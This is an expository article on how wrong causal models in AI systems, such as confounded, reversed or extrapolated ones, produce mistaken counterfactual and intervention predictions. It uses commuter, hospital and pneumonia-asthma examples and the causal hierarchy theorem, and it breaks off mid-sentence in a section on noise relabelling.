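# Wrong causal models in AI systems and the mistaken counterfactual predictions they produce

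## What a causal model is and what a counterfactual question asks

A causal model describes which variables influence which, and how, so that one can work out what follows when somebody changes one of them from outside. Doctors use such models to choose treatments, and economists use them to advise on taxes. An AI system that plans or explains needs something that serves the same purpose. To plan, it has to predict what each available action would cause. To explain a past event, such as a crash or a refused loan, it often has to work out whether a different action would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual question, which asks what would have happened in an observed case if one thing had been different and the hidden circumstances had been the same.

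Such systems learn largely from factual data, which record what happened under the action actually taken but not what would have happened under the alternatives. A causal model can fit these data closely even if its arrows, equations or treatment of unobserved inputs do not match the real process. It is still a wrong causal model, and the error may go unnoticed until someone asks about an action that nobody took.

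### Arrows, equations and hidden causes

Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, work through an example in which a commuter has two routes to work, here called the bridge and the tunnel. On half of all mornings, traffic is bad across town and both routes are slow. On the other half, a route is clear unless it has had an accident, which happens on each route with probability 1/2, independently of the other. The commuter chooses between them by tossing a coin.

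The causal graph of this story has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Arrows run to the journey from the choice of route, town-wide traffic, and each of the two possible accidents. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) stress in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* that the missing arrows matter too. Omitting an arrow from the route to town-wide traffic means claiming that one commuter's choice does not congest the town.

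A structural causal model adds to the graph an equation for each variable and a probability distribution over the unobserved inputs. Write T = 1 for the tunnel and T = 0 for the bridge, Y = 1 for a slow journey and Y = 0 for a clear one, U = 1 for bad traffic all over town, and U₁ = 1 and U₀ = 1 for an accident in the tunnel and on the bridge. The equation for the journey is then

Y = T · max(U, U₁) + (1 − T) · max(U, U₀).

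When she takes the tunnel, the second term drops out, and the journey is slow if there is trouble in the town or in the tunnel. The three unobserved inputs behave like three fair coins. They are hidden disturbances, which are unobserved influences on the outcome of a particular event, such as a gust of wind that pushes a thrown ball off course.

An intervention, written do(X = x), sets a variable from outside, cutting it off from its usual causes. It replaces the equation that normally determines the variable with a constant and leaves every other equation unchanged. In the graph, it removes the arrows into that variable. If the commuter's employer orders her to take the bridge, T = 0 replaces the coin toss and the town's traffic goes on as before.

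In a variation on Hardt and Recht's story, the commuter hears a traffic report before she leaves, and she takes the tunnel on three quarters of the bad mornings and the bridge on three quarters of the good ones. Town-wide traffic now influences both which route she takes and whether it is clear. This makes it a confounder, a common cause of two variables that makes them correlate even if neither affects the other. She will record the bridge as clear on 3/8 of the mornings she used it and the tunnel as clear on only 1/8. But the bridge is no better than the tunnel. If an employer ordered her to take either one every day, she would find it clear on 1/4 of mornings.

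### What she sees, what she does, what would have happened

In *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three kinds. Association concerns what one observation reveals about another, for example that a customer who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss. Intervention concerns what follows from an act, such as doubling a price. Past sales alone cannot settle this, because customers may react to the new price in ways the old records do not show. Counterfactuals concern a case that has already happened, such as whether aspirin was what stopped a headache. In symbols, the three are P(y | x), P(y | do(x)) and P(y_x | x′, y′). The last is the probability that the outcome would have been y under x, given that x′ and y′ in fact occurred.

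Suppose the commuter took the tunnel this morning and the journey was slow. Would the bridge have been clear? In the version with the coin toss, Hardt and Recht's answer is a probability of 1/6. Before she set out, the probability that the bridge would escape both bad traffic and an accident was 1/4, but the slow journey is evidence of bad traffic in town. Four combinations of town traffic and tunnel accident were equally likely at the start, and the slow journey rules out the one with good traffic and no accident. Only one of the remaining three has good traffic, so the chance of good traffic falls from 1/2 to 1/3, and the chance of a clear bridge falls from 1/4 to 1/6. If she chose by the traffic report, the chance of a clear bridge falls further, to 1/14, because taking the tunnel already makes bad traffic more likely. In that version the chance of a clear bridge is 3/8 in the diary, 1/4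 under an order, and 1/14 for this morning after a slow tunnel.

Bareinboim and colleagues describe an invented medical case in which a drug looks beneficial but would lower survival if everyone took it. A quarter of the patients have a natural resistance to a disease; the drug helps these patients and harms the rest. Doctors prescribe it mostly to people with high blood pressure, a symptom that only resistant patients show. Survival is 0.74 among those who took the drug and 0.32 among those who did not, but this comparison is misleading because the doctors gave the drug mostly to patients it helps. Survival would be 0.25 if everyone took the drug and 0.40 if nobody did. Of the untreated patients who died, only about 2% would have survived if they had taken it.

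A quantity is identified if the available data, together with the stated assumptions, fix it uniquely. The diary by itself identifies the commuter's 3/8. To get the 1/4 without giving any orders, one also needs the causal graph and a record of the town's traffic. One takes the share of clear bridge journeys separately for good mornings (1/2) and bad mornings (0), then weights each share by how common that kind of morning is, which gives 1/2 · 1/2 + 1/2 · 0 = 1/4. Hardt and Recht call this the adjustment formula. If nobody recorded the town's traffic, one cannot apply the formula, and the diary does not identify the effect. Answering a counterfactual question takes still more information, usually the equations themselves. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that in almost every structural causal model, data of one kind are not enough to answer every question of the next kind. *The Three Layer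 Causal Hierarchy* explains that experiments fall short for counterfactuals because nobody can re-run a trial on patients who took a drug to see how the same patients would have done without it.

### Abduction, action, prediction

There is a procedure for computing a counterfactual from a structural causal model, and a one-line equation is enough to illustrate it. Let Y = 2X + U, where Y is a commuter's journey time in minutes, X is the distance in kilometres, and U is the delay specific to a given morning. One morning the commuter drives 10 km in 27 minutes. How long would a 6 km route have taken that morning?

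Abduction means inferring the hidden circumstances, U, from what happened. Here U = 27 − 2 · 10 = 7, a delay of seven minutes. Action means setting X to its new value, 6, regardless of what normally determines it. Prediction means computing Y again from the same equation with the new X and the same U, which gives Y = 2 · 6 + 7 = 19 minutes.

Someone who skipped abduction and used an average delay of, say, 3 minutes would get 15 minutes. That is a good forecast for a 6 km drive on an unspecified morning, but it is wrong for this one. *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) relates the procedure to Pearl's three kinds of question in the same way. The procedure computes the effect of an intervention if abduction is left out, and is ordinary inference from observations if action is left out.

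The same method works with several equations. *Spatio-Temporal Graphical Counterfactuals* (2024) uses X₂ = 0.5X₁ + U₂ and X₃ = 0.7X₁ + 0.4X₂ + U₃, with observed values X₁ = 0.5, X₂ = 1 and X₃ = 1.5. Solving for U₂ and U₃ gives 0.75 for both. If X₂ is then set to 2, it no longer depends on X₁, and X₃ becomes 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.75 = 1.9.

In these linear examples the observation determines the hidden terms exactly, but often it leaves several possibilities, as the commuter's slow tunnel left three combinations. Abduction then yields a probability distribution over the hidden circumstances, which the other two steps use. Sinnott, Karimi and Kohandel (2026), in *Probabilistic Counterfactual Inference for Discrete Outcomes in Gaussian-Process Causal Models*, describe abduction as typically the hardest step, because how to isolate the hidden term depends on the form of the equations.

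The recipe uses the standard reading of "had she taken the bridge", which keeps the background conditions and breaks a law, namely the habit that led her to the tunnel. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) develops another reading, in which the laws stay intact and the background changes. On that reading, had she taken the bridge, the traffic report would probably have been good. People do talk that way, but the standard reading is the useful one for judging an action, because choosing the bridge would not have reduced the traffic.

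### Where an AI system's causal model sits

Sometimes designers write the causal model themselves, as equations for a vehicle's braking or as a graph of how a disease produces its symptoms. Others can then check the model's causal assumptions and dispute them.

Other systems learn a dynamics model, which takes the current state and an action and predicts the next state. Training adjusts the model until its predictions match recorded sequences. Such a component is usually called a world model, though *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) finds no consensus on what the term covers. Broadly, a world model is the part of an AI system, explicit or implied by its behaviour, that predicts how its environment responds to actions. The Shanghai team starts from a loop in which an agent observes part of the environment's state and acts,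 the state changes, and the agent receives a new partial observation. On this account, a useful world model must predict how the environment changes under intervention, not only how observations vary together. Training may not produce a model that can do this. A network trained only on the commuter's diary would do best by predicting a clear bridge on 3/8 of mornings.

A causal model may also exist only in the pattern of a system's choices. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, study how agents handle distribution shifts, which are differences between the conditions of a system's training and the conditions of its use. They treat these shifts as interventions on the environment, such as a change in the accident rate on the bridge. An agent's regret is how much worse it does than the best available policy, or rule for choosing actions. Richens and Everitt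 show that, in a certain class of decision problems, an observer could reconstruct an approximate causal model from the agent's choices alone if its regret stayed low across a large enough set of shifts. The observer looks for the points at which the agent's choice changes. If a navigation program switches from the bridge to the tunnel once accidents on the bridge pass a certain rate, the switching point reflects an expectation about the tunnel, even if no part of the program stores that expectation.

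### Four faults

A causal model's counterfactuals can go wrong in four ways, wherever the model is located. Three correspond to the tasks into which Sinnott and colleagues divide earlier work: finding the graph, fitting equations on a given graph, and coupling outcomes under different actions. Each of these can fail while the others succeed. The fourth can occur even when the model has no errors.

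Wrong arrows are the most familiar error in a causal model. An analyst who reads the commuter's diary and misses the arrow from town traffic to route will predict a clear bridge on 3/8 of mornings under an order, but the true figure is 1/4. Arrows can also point backwards. Bareinboim and colleagues compare a chain in which X influences Z and Z influences Y with the reverse chain, from Y through Z to X. In both, each link copies its cause with occasional errors. The two chains generate identical records but differ in what happens when X is set to 1. If each link errs one time in ten, Y then equals 1 with probability 0.82 in the forward chain and 0.5 in the reversed one, where setting X has no effect on Y.

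A causal model can have the correct arrows but the wrong equations. Suppose the commuter's model uses 3 minutes per kilometre when the true figure is 2. Her 10 km drive took 27 minutes, so the model gives a delay of −3 minutes. It then predicts that the 6 km route would have taken 15 minutes, when it would really have taken 19.

A model can also have the wrong coupling, which is the rule that matches an outcome under one action with the outcome under another action in the same event. If we ignore accidents, the bridge and the tunnel might each be clear on half of all mornings. They might be clear on the same mornings, because the weather governs both, or the bridge might be clear exactly when the tunnel is slow, because the town's cars have to use one or the other. Her diary can't show which is true, and neither can an experiment that assigns her routes at random, since she drives only one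 route each morning. Yet on a morning when the tunnel was slow, the bridge would certainly have been slow in the first case and certainly clear in the second. Bareinboim and colleagues construct such a pair of models for a patient who took a treatment and died. The models give the same predictions for every record and every trial, but the probability that this patient would have survived untreated is 0 in one and 1 in the other.

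*Causal Structure Learning* (2017), following the statistician Philip Dawid, concludes that any claim about how the hidden terms under different interventions go together is untestable in principle, because those terms never appear together. That seems right about data, but knowledge of the mechanism (whether weather or overflow drives the traffic) can make one coupling more reasonable than another. A good fit to the observations will not help with that choice. Sinnott and colleagues applied a coupling meant for unordered categories to ordered ones, using synthetic data for which they knew the true counterfactuals. Counterfactual error roughly tripled even where the fit remained comparable, and more data did not reduce it.

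Someone can also put the wrong question to a correct model. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) studies world models that generate video of the road ahead. In one case, a car with a camera approaches an intersection, and the recording then shows a red car emerging from a side street. The counterfactual question is what the camera would have recorded had its car accelerated. The common practice is to give the model the video from before the red car appears, H, and the new action, a′, and to treat the output as the counterfactual. But the output is a draw from p(Y | H, a′), a forecast for any episode that began this way. The counterfactual is p(Y_a′ | H, F⁺), where F⁺ is the rest of the recording, including the sighting of the red car. Because the common practice leaves out F⁺, it skips the abduction step. The paper could check the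 answer because it used CARLA, a driving simulator that can rerun the same world under a different action, and kept to a time span of about a second, too short for other drivers to react. The red car still emerges in the rerun but is missing from the generated video. Even a perfect forecasting model would miss it on some attempts, because H does not show whether a car is about to come out.

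## How an error in the causal model becomes a wrong counterfactual

### A missing common cause

Treated patients can recover less often than untreated ones even when the treatment helps both the mildly and the severely ill. Take 1,000 invented patients, half of them severely ill. Doctors treat 80% of the severe patients and 20% of the mild ones. A mild patient recovers with probability 0.8 without treatment and 0.9 with it. For a severe patient, the figures are 0.3 and 0.5. The hospital's records would then look like this:

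| | Treated | Of these, recovered | Untreated | Of these, recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400 | 200 | 100 | 30 |
| Mild | 100 | 90 | 400 | 320 |
| All | 500 | 290 (58%) | 500 | 350 (70%) |

If doctors treated everyone, the recovery rate would be ½ · 0.9 + ½ · 0.5 = 0.70. If they treated no one, it would be ½ · 0.8 + ½ · 0.3 = 0.55. The treatment therefore raises the recovery rate by 0.15. Now suppose a model contains only treatment and recovery, with an arrow from treatment to recovery. It fits the records of those two variables exactly, but it uses only the bottom row, so it predicts a recovery rate of 0.58 if everyone gets the treatment and 0.70 if no one does, a decrease of 0.12.

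The same model is wrong about patients whose cases are already closed. Of the 500 treated patients, 290 recovered. Without treatment, 400 · 0.3 + 100 · 0.8 = 200 of them would have done so, which means that the treatment added 90 recoveries. The model without severity applies the untreated rate of 0.70 to the same 500 people, gets 350, and concludes that the treatment cost 60 recoveries. (These totals don't depend on the coupling, though the answer for any one patient does.)

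Severity lowers the untreated recovery rate by 0.5, and the share of severe patients is 0.6 higher in the treated group than in the untreated group. Multiplying these gives the size of the error, 0.30, which is how much the groups' recovery rates would differ even if nobody had received the treatment. The real benefit to the treated patients is 0.18, so the treatment appears to lower recovery by 0.12 (0.18 − 0.30 = −0.12). The records become more misleading when doctors are more careful to reserve the treatment for severe patients. If they treated 95% of severe patients and 5% of mild ones, the apparent loss would grow to 0.255, with the same drug and the same patients.

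An AI agent's own past choices can create this problem. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that enters a forest and meets either a teddy bear or a grizzly, with equal probability. Hugging the teddy gives a reward of 1, hugging the grizzly gives −0.5, and running away gives 0. The agent's model predicts the reward from the actions alone, without including which bear appeared. Hugging whichever bear appears would give an average reward of 0.5 · 1 − 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.25. But if the agent has mostly hugged teddies and run from grizzlies, its model will estimate the value of "visit the forest, then hug" as close to 1. For example, if 95% of its past hugs went to teddies, the estimate will be 0.925.

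Rezende and colleagues then let the agent stay at home for a reward of 0.6. Staying home is the better choice, because even an agent that always reacts correctly to the bear averages only 0.5 in the forest. A planner that relies on the model goes to the forest anyway. More generally, they argue that any information an agent used to choose its actions, but that its model does not receive, confounds the model. Designers often leave information out on purpose, because predicting every future image takes a lot of computation. MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, uses a partial model like this.

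### An arrow that points the wrong way

In a footnote, Rezende and colleagues mention that a medical model could learn that leaving the hospital makes people more likely to be healthy, when people actually leave because they have recovered.

A pair of equations shows how such a reversal affects a counterfactual. Let X be a normal variable with mean 0 and variance 1, and let Y = 0.8X + N, where N is independent normal noise with mean 0 and variance 0.36. The variance of Y is 0.64 + 0.36 = 1, and the correlation between X and Y is 0.8. The reversed model starts with Y as a normal variable with mean 0 and variance 1 and sets X = 0.8Y + M, where M is independent normal noise with mean 0 and variance 0.36. Both models have the same means, variances and correlation. For normal variables like these, those quantities determine the whole joint distribution, so the two models fit every possible dataset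 equally well.

Suppose we observe X = 1 and Y = 1 and want to know what Y would have been if X had been 2. In the true model, abduction gives N = 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, so Y would have been 0.8 · 2 + 0.2 = 1.8. In the reversed model, X has no influence on Y, so Y stays at 1. If Y had been 2 instead, X would still have been 1, but the reversed model gives 1.8. Someone planning with the reversed model would therefore not use X to change Y, and would try to change X by changing Y, which would not work.

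### Cases that never reach the data

If you toss two fair coins many times and keep only the tosses with at least one head, three equally common combinations remain: two heads, heads then tails, and tails then heads. Among these, the second coin always shows heads when the first shows tails, but only half the time when the first shows heads. The coins have a correlation of −1/2 in the kept tosses, although neither affects the other and they have no common cause.

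A model trained on the kept cases can fit them perfectly with an arrow from the first coin to the second, even though the coins are correlated only because of the rule for keeping cases. For a case of heads then tails, the model will predict that if the first coin had landed tails, the second would have landed heads. In reality, the second coin would still have landed tails, and the case would have been left out of the dataset.

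Hospital records are filtered in this way. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023) point out in *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* that clinicians often order a test because they suspect an abnormal result. The recorded values therefore differ from those the same test would have found in untested patients. The decision to test can also depend on the hospital, the clinical team, or how the patient arrived, and some of these circumstances are never recorded.

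### An equation that holds only where the data lie

A wrong equation can fit well wherever there are data and fail badly elsewhere. Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* illustrates this with a straight line fitted to part of a quadratic curve. A car's braking distance roughly follows such a curve, growing with the square of its speed. A rule of thumb for the distance in metres is to divide the speed in km/h by 10 and square the result, which gives 25 m at 50 km/h and 100 m at 100 km/h.

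Suppose all the training data on braking distance come from city driving, spread evenly between 30 and 50 km/h. The best straight line through them is 0.8v − 15.7. It is off by at most 0.7 m in this range, an error that ordinary variation in road surfaces would hide. But at 100 km/h it predicts 64 m instead of 100, and at 10 km/h it predicts a negative distance. Steinhardt stresses that the best-fitting line depends on which part of the curve the data cover. Data from 80 to 100 km/h would have produced the line 1.8v − 80.7, whose slope is more than twice as steep.

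Abduction doesn't correct the error. Suppose a car braked from 50 km/h on a slightly slippery road and stopped after 26 m, one metre more than usual. At 100 km/h, it would have needed 101 m if the road again added a metre. The linear model predicts 24.3 m at 50 km/h, so abduction attributes the other 1.7 m to the hidden disturbance, although 0.7 m of that is the model's own error. With the same 1.7 m added, the model predicts 66 m at 100 km/h. If a pedestrian had been standing 80 m ahead, the model would wrongly imply that speed made no difference, because it predicts that the car would have stopped in time at either speed.

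### Errors that grow from step to step

Many plans require a chain of predictions, each of which takes the previous one as its input. Suppose that a model makes a new error of at most ε at each step, and that each step multiplies any error already present by at most L. After H steps the error is at most

ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1)) = ε(L^H − 1)/(L − 1) when L ≠ 1,

or εH when L = 1. L is known as a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how far one step can push two nearby states apart. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) established its central role both in multi-step prediction errors and in errors about how much an action is worth. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the growth as roughly εL^H/(L − 1) and warns that long predictions can amplify small errors very quickly unless the dynamics pull nearby states together.

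With a one-step error of 1 cm and a prediction of 20 steps, the total error never exceeds 5 cm if L = 0.8, but it can reach 20 cm if L = 1 and 1.87 m if L = 1.2. Testing the model one step at a time would show the same 1 cm error in all three cases. These are worst-case limits, and in practice some errors cancel. Planners often evaluate the whole path, not only its end, so the errors at each step add up. With L = 1, the worst-case errors are 1 cm, 2 cm, 3 cm and so on, and their sum grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) treats this "horizon-squared" growth as a major problem for learned models.

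In experiments, how prediction errors develop depends a great deal on the system being predicted. Lambert and Pister (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, varied the system, the data collection and the model's training, and found that the system's own dynamics had the strongest effect on the size and shape of the error. Li, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *SmallWorlds*, tested four kinds of model on simple simulated motions with no randomness or hidden variables. One of them, MoSim, which learns how the state changes from moment to moment, had relatively low error over short spans, but its error grew exponentially over longer ones. Li and colleagues link this growth to the fact that MoSim computes each state only from the one before. In a task with a spinning object, however, errors shrank over time, probably because the object came to rest.

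A counterfactual about a long event is especially prone to this problem. The actual course of the event is on record, but the whole alternative has to be predicted, often in conditions that the training data barely cover. A planner has no record of any of its options, so it compares one prediction with another. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) concludes that a planner can choose the wrong action even when standard measures of prediction look acceptable, and that a model's reliability over a short span does not show that it predicts later consequences reliably.

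### The pneumonia model that rated asthma as protective

In the 1990s a US research project tried to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) used records of 14,199 adults admitted to 78 hospitals in 1987 and 1988. The records included 46 findings from around the time of admission, such as age, breathing rate and whether the patient had asthma. They also showed whether the patient died in hospital, as about 11% did. The researchers trained eight kinds of model on 9,847 of these cases and tested them on the rest. The predictions were good, since fewer than 1.5% of patients died among the 30% that a model rated most likely to survive.

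On a pneumonia dataset, a method that produces readable rules learned that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than other patients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that the pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that their death rate fell below the average.

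Asthma thus made pneumonia more dangerous, but it also led doctors to provide better care, which more than made up for the danger. None of the 46 findings recorded intensive care, so a model could learn only the net result. For the same reason, the explanation comes from what people knew of hospital practice, and nobody could have found it in these records alone. Sending an asthma patient home would take away the care and leave the danger, so the rule was wrong for the decision it was meant to support, even though it was accurate for patients who got the usual treatment.

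The project never tried its most accurate models, which were neural networks, on patients. On one dataset, a neural network scored 0.86 and logistic regression, a simpler statistical method, scored 0.77, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking of patients by risk. The researchers still chose logistic regression. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could see the weight it gave to asthma and change it. They could have corrected the asthma pattern in the neural network too, but they could not tell what similar patterns it had learned.

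Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a readable model on the 14,199 records and found the asthma pattern again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, and the researchers suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care. The model also predicted a lower risk for patients with no recorded value for blood urea nitrogen, a test that can reveal kidney damage. Doctors probably skipped the test for people who looked well, so a missing test helps predict low risk, but cancelling a patient's test would not lower that patient's risk.

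Lasko and colleagues object to others retelling the story as a case of machine learning picking up a misleading pattern. In their view, the model estimated how likely a patient was to survive with the usual hospital care, but its users wanted to know how likely the patient was to survive at home. The original researchers knew about this gap. Cooper and colleagues state the assumption that a patient with a very low risk of dying in hospital would also have a very low risk at home, which does not hold for asthma patients. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, had already made the same assumption explicit, because the database contained no patients treated at home.

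Lasko and colleagues also object to the repair that Caruana and colleagues propose, which is to delete the asthma term or redraw it by hand. I think their diagnosis is better, because no weight learned only from hospital patients could show what happens at home, and an edited weight expresses a doctor's judgement about a question the data do not cover. But the two groups disagree mostly about the remedy. In slides from a later talk, Caruana (2022) says the unedited model is right for a health insurer, who wants to know how many patients will die under existing care, but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. The ideal data would come from a trial that randomly assigned patients to home or hospital, but Cooper and colleagues ruled this out as unethical because some severely ill patients would have been assigned to home.

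### Why more data of the same kind does not help

Cooper and colleagues also trained neural networks on samples of different sizes and saw little prospect of further improvement beyond about 3,000 cases. More hospital records would not have removed the asthma rule either, because if every hospital sends asthma patients to intensive care, each new record adds evidence that asthma patients tend to survive.

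Steinhardt distinguishes this kind of error from overfitting, in which a model with too little data mistakes noise for a pattern. Overfitting fades as data accumulate because noise differs from one sample to the next, but a missing confounder or a filter on the data biases every sample in the same direction. A commenter on Steinhardt's post objects that a capable learner would try other curves until it found the quadratic. The objection holds for the braking example if the data are precise enough to reveal the bend. It doesn't help with the 1,000 patients, because the model already fits their data perfectly. Rezende and colleagues note that when a confounder is unobserved, neither a larger dataset nor a more flexible model will generally recover the effect of an action.

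More data only make the wrong answer look more certain. Suppose an analyst compares treated and untreated patients without knowing their severity, and the sample recovery rates are exactly 0.58 for treated patients and 0.70 for untreated patients. With 40 patients, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of treatment runs from about −0.42 to +0.18, which still includes the true value of +0.15. With 1,000 patients it runs from −0.18 to −0.06, and with 100,000 it runs from −0.126 to −0.114, so the analyst would be almost sure, wrongly, that the treatment does harm. The interval accounts only for random variation in which patients entered the sample, and that is the only source of error that extra patients reduce. Recording severity for the first 1,000 patients would have helped far more, because the adjustment formula would then give an effect of +0.15, with an interval from about 0.09 to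 0.21.

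## The view that prediction alone cannot tell a right causal model from a wrong one

Judea Pearl, Elias Bareinboim and their colleagues think that cases like the pneumonia records are common, and that a model which predicts well, even on plenty of data, may still have its causes wrong. In their view, observational data almost never settle questions about interventions, and data from interventions almost never settle counterfactual questions, however large the dataset or the model. They support this with a theorem, which other researchers have since applied to neural networks and world models.

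### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues consider all structural causal models that share the same observed variables, for example treatment and recovery. Write M ~₁ M′ if two models agree on every association, M ~₂ M′ if they also agree on the result of every intervention, and M ~₃ M′ if they agree on every counterfactual as well. Let M be the true model. If M ~₁ M′ always implied M ~₂ M′, an analyst could fit any model to the records and trust its predictions about actions, because all the models that fit would agree. The causal hierarchy theorem rules this out. For almost every M,

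- some M′ satisfies M ~₁ M′ but not M ~₂ M′, and
- some M″ satisfies M ~₂ M″ but not M ~₃ M″.

Observational data therefore do not settle interventions, and experimental data do not settle counterfactuals, even if the supply of both is unlimited.

Every causal model has a rival that generates the same records but predicts different effects of actions, and the proof shows how to build it. If the variables depend on each other, one can replace the causal links with a single hidden cause that produces them all. In the new model, changing one variable does not affect any other. If the variables are independent, one can add an effect that the records do not show. Suppose that half of a hospital's treated patients recover, and so do half of its untreated patients. The treatment may do nothing. But the records would be the same in a case equivalent to one of Bareinboim and colleagues' examples,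 where the patients form four equally large groups. Two groups recover with or without treatment, one never recovers, and one recovers only with treatment. The doctors treat only the group that never recovers and one of the two that always do. Treating everyone would then raise the recovery rate from 1/2 to 3/4.

For the second part, the proof takes a small share of cases and changes which outcomes go together in the same case, without changing the result of any experiment.

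"Almost every" has an exact meaning here. If there are finitely many variables with finitely many values, a model's answers to all counterfactual questions reduce to a finite list of probabilities, so one can treat each model as a point in a finite-dimensional space. The points at which one kind of data settles the next kind of question have a total volume of zero, just as the diagonal of a square has no area. A model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being one of them. Ibeling and Icard (2021) reach a similar result in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, using a topological notion of size. They show that substantive causal inference without assumptions is possible only in a "meager" set of models, meaning one that can be assembled from a sequence of sets that are each full of gaps.

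The exceptions can have zero volume and still be common in practice. Bareinboim and colleagues give the example of a variable Y that always equals X, like a lamp that is on exactly when its switch is on. Experiments are enough to determine every counterfactual about such a lamp, because no hidden disturbance comes between the switch and the light. Engineers deliberately try to build machines that behave like this, rather than choosing designs at random.

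The theorem also gives no minimum size for the disagreement. In another of Bareinboim and colleagues' examples, two models predict the same results for every experiment but differ by 0.005 in the probability that a patient would survive both with and without high blood pressure. So for most systems, the theorem guarantees that a model could fit the data and still give a wrong answer, but the error might be tiny or total, as it was for the patient whose chance of surviving untreated was 0 in one model and 1 in the other.

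### Three graphs that fit the same records

Records narrow down the graph but do not always identify it. A third graph, X ← Z → Y, in which Z is a common cause, can generate the same records as the earlier chain, X → Z → Y, and its reverse, X ← Z ← Y. In all three, X and Y are correlated but become independent given Z, and the graphs imply no other independence. Graphs that imply the same independences are called Markov equivalent, and observational data cannot distinguish them without further assumptions about the equations.

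Suppose as before that each variable is 1 half the time, and that each link copies its cause with one error in ten. The three graphs then agree on every record but disagree about interventions:

| Graph | Chance that Y = 1 after do(X = 1) | Chance that Y = 1 after do(Z = 1) | Chance that X = 1 after do(Z = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X → Z → Y | 0.82 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| X ← Z → Y | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| X ← Z ← Y | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

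An experiment on Z would distinguish all three graphs, because each gives a different pair of results in the last two columns. An experiment on X would leave two of them possible.

The graph X → Z ← Y is not equivalent to these, because X and Y are independent but become correlated once one knows Z, like the two coins that were correlated only among the tosses that someone kept. Verma and Pearl proved in 1990 that two graphs without hidden common causes are Markov equivalent if and only if they link the same pairs of variables and have the same places where arrows from two unlinked variables meet.

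To use this rule on data, an analyst has to assume faithfulness, which means that any independence in the records comes from the graph and not from effects that happen to cancel. This assumption would exclude the hospital with four groups of patients, where the doctors' choices exactly hide the benefit of the treatment. Bareinboim and colleagues consider the assumption arguably mild and note that analysts who make it can often recover fragments of the graph from observational data.

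### Why a larger network does not help

A large enough neural network can approximate any function, but training it on many records does not guarantee that it will learn the right mechanisms. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes what a network can represent from what it can learn. It defines a neural causal model as a structural causal model whose equations are neural networks and whose hidden inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1. It proves that for every structural causal model with finitely many possible observations, some neural causal model gives the same answers to all questions about associations, interventions and counterfactuals.

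Xia and colleagues then prove that the causal hierarchy theorem holds for these networks too. A network with the right mechanisms exists, but other networks match the records equally well and predict different effects, and training on the records does not favor any one of them. They quote a blunter version of this claim from *The Book of Why*, where Pearl and his co-author write that deep-learning systems will never be able to answer questions about interventions if they use only observational data and have no causal model.

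Describing the world more coarsely does not help either. World models often compress a camera image of many thousands of pixels into a much smaller set of variables. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) proves a version of the theorem for high-level models that summarise detailed ones. Even if the high-level model matches all the observational data, it is almost never guaranteed to match the effects of interventions in the detailed system.

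### Same experiments, opposite counterfactuals

A robot that tries actions at random produces experimental data, so its world model can get past the first gap in the hierarchy. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) is about the second gap. Its central example is a continuous version of the commuter example, in which the bridge and tunnel might be clear on the same mornings or on opposite ones.

Suppose a boat crosses a river with a hidden current and lands somewhere on a scale from 0 to 1. Under action a it lands at U, which is equally likely to be anywhere on the scale. Under action a′ it lands at U again if one mechanism is right, and at 1 − U if another is. Since 1 − U is also equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, an experiment that tries each action a million times will give essentially the same distribution of landing points in both cases. But if the boat took action a and landed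 at 0.9, then under a′ it would have landed at 0.9 by the first mechanism and at 0.1 by the second.

The observation doesn't help someone who cannot rule out either mechanism. To minimize the average squared error in the worse of the two cases, they would have to answer 0.5 every time, which is also the best answer for someone who never saw where the boat landed. *WorldKernel* (2026), another paper on the subject, equates a world model with a coupling.

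### Relabelling the noise

A generative model, which produces random samples instead of a single forecast, may seem to avoid this problem. It draws a random number n, called the noise, and turns it into an outcome with a function T_a that depends on the action a. If T_a is invertible, one can recover the noise that would have produced an observed outcome y, then feed the same noise into the function for another action a′. This procedure gives the counterfactual T_a′(T_a⁻¹(y)) and looks just like abduction, action and prediction.

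The data do not show how values of the noise under one action correspond to values under another. For example, a model might predict a drone's position in metres as 5 + n under action a and 8 + n under a′, where n is normal noise with mean 0 and variance 1. If the drone takes action a and ends up at 6.5 m, then n = 1.5, and the model's counterfactual for a′ is 9.5 m. If the second formula were 8 − n instead, the predictions for a′ would stay the same, because n and −n have the same distribution. But the counterfactual would be 8 − 1.5 = 6.5 m, which implies that the drone would have ended up in the same place under either action.

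Theorem 2.2 of *Counterfactual World Models* generalises this. For each action, choose any invertible relabelling G_a that leaves the distribution of the noise unchanged, such as swapping n for −n, and replace T_a with T_a ∘ G_a, which means relabelling first and then applying T_a. All the predicted distributions stay the same, while the counterfactual changes to
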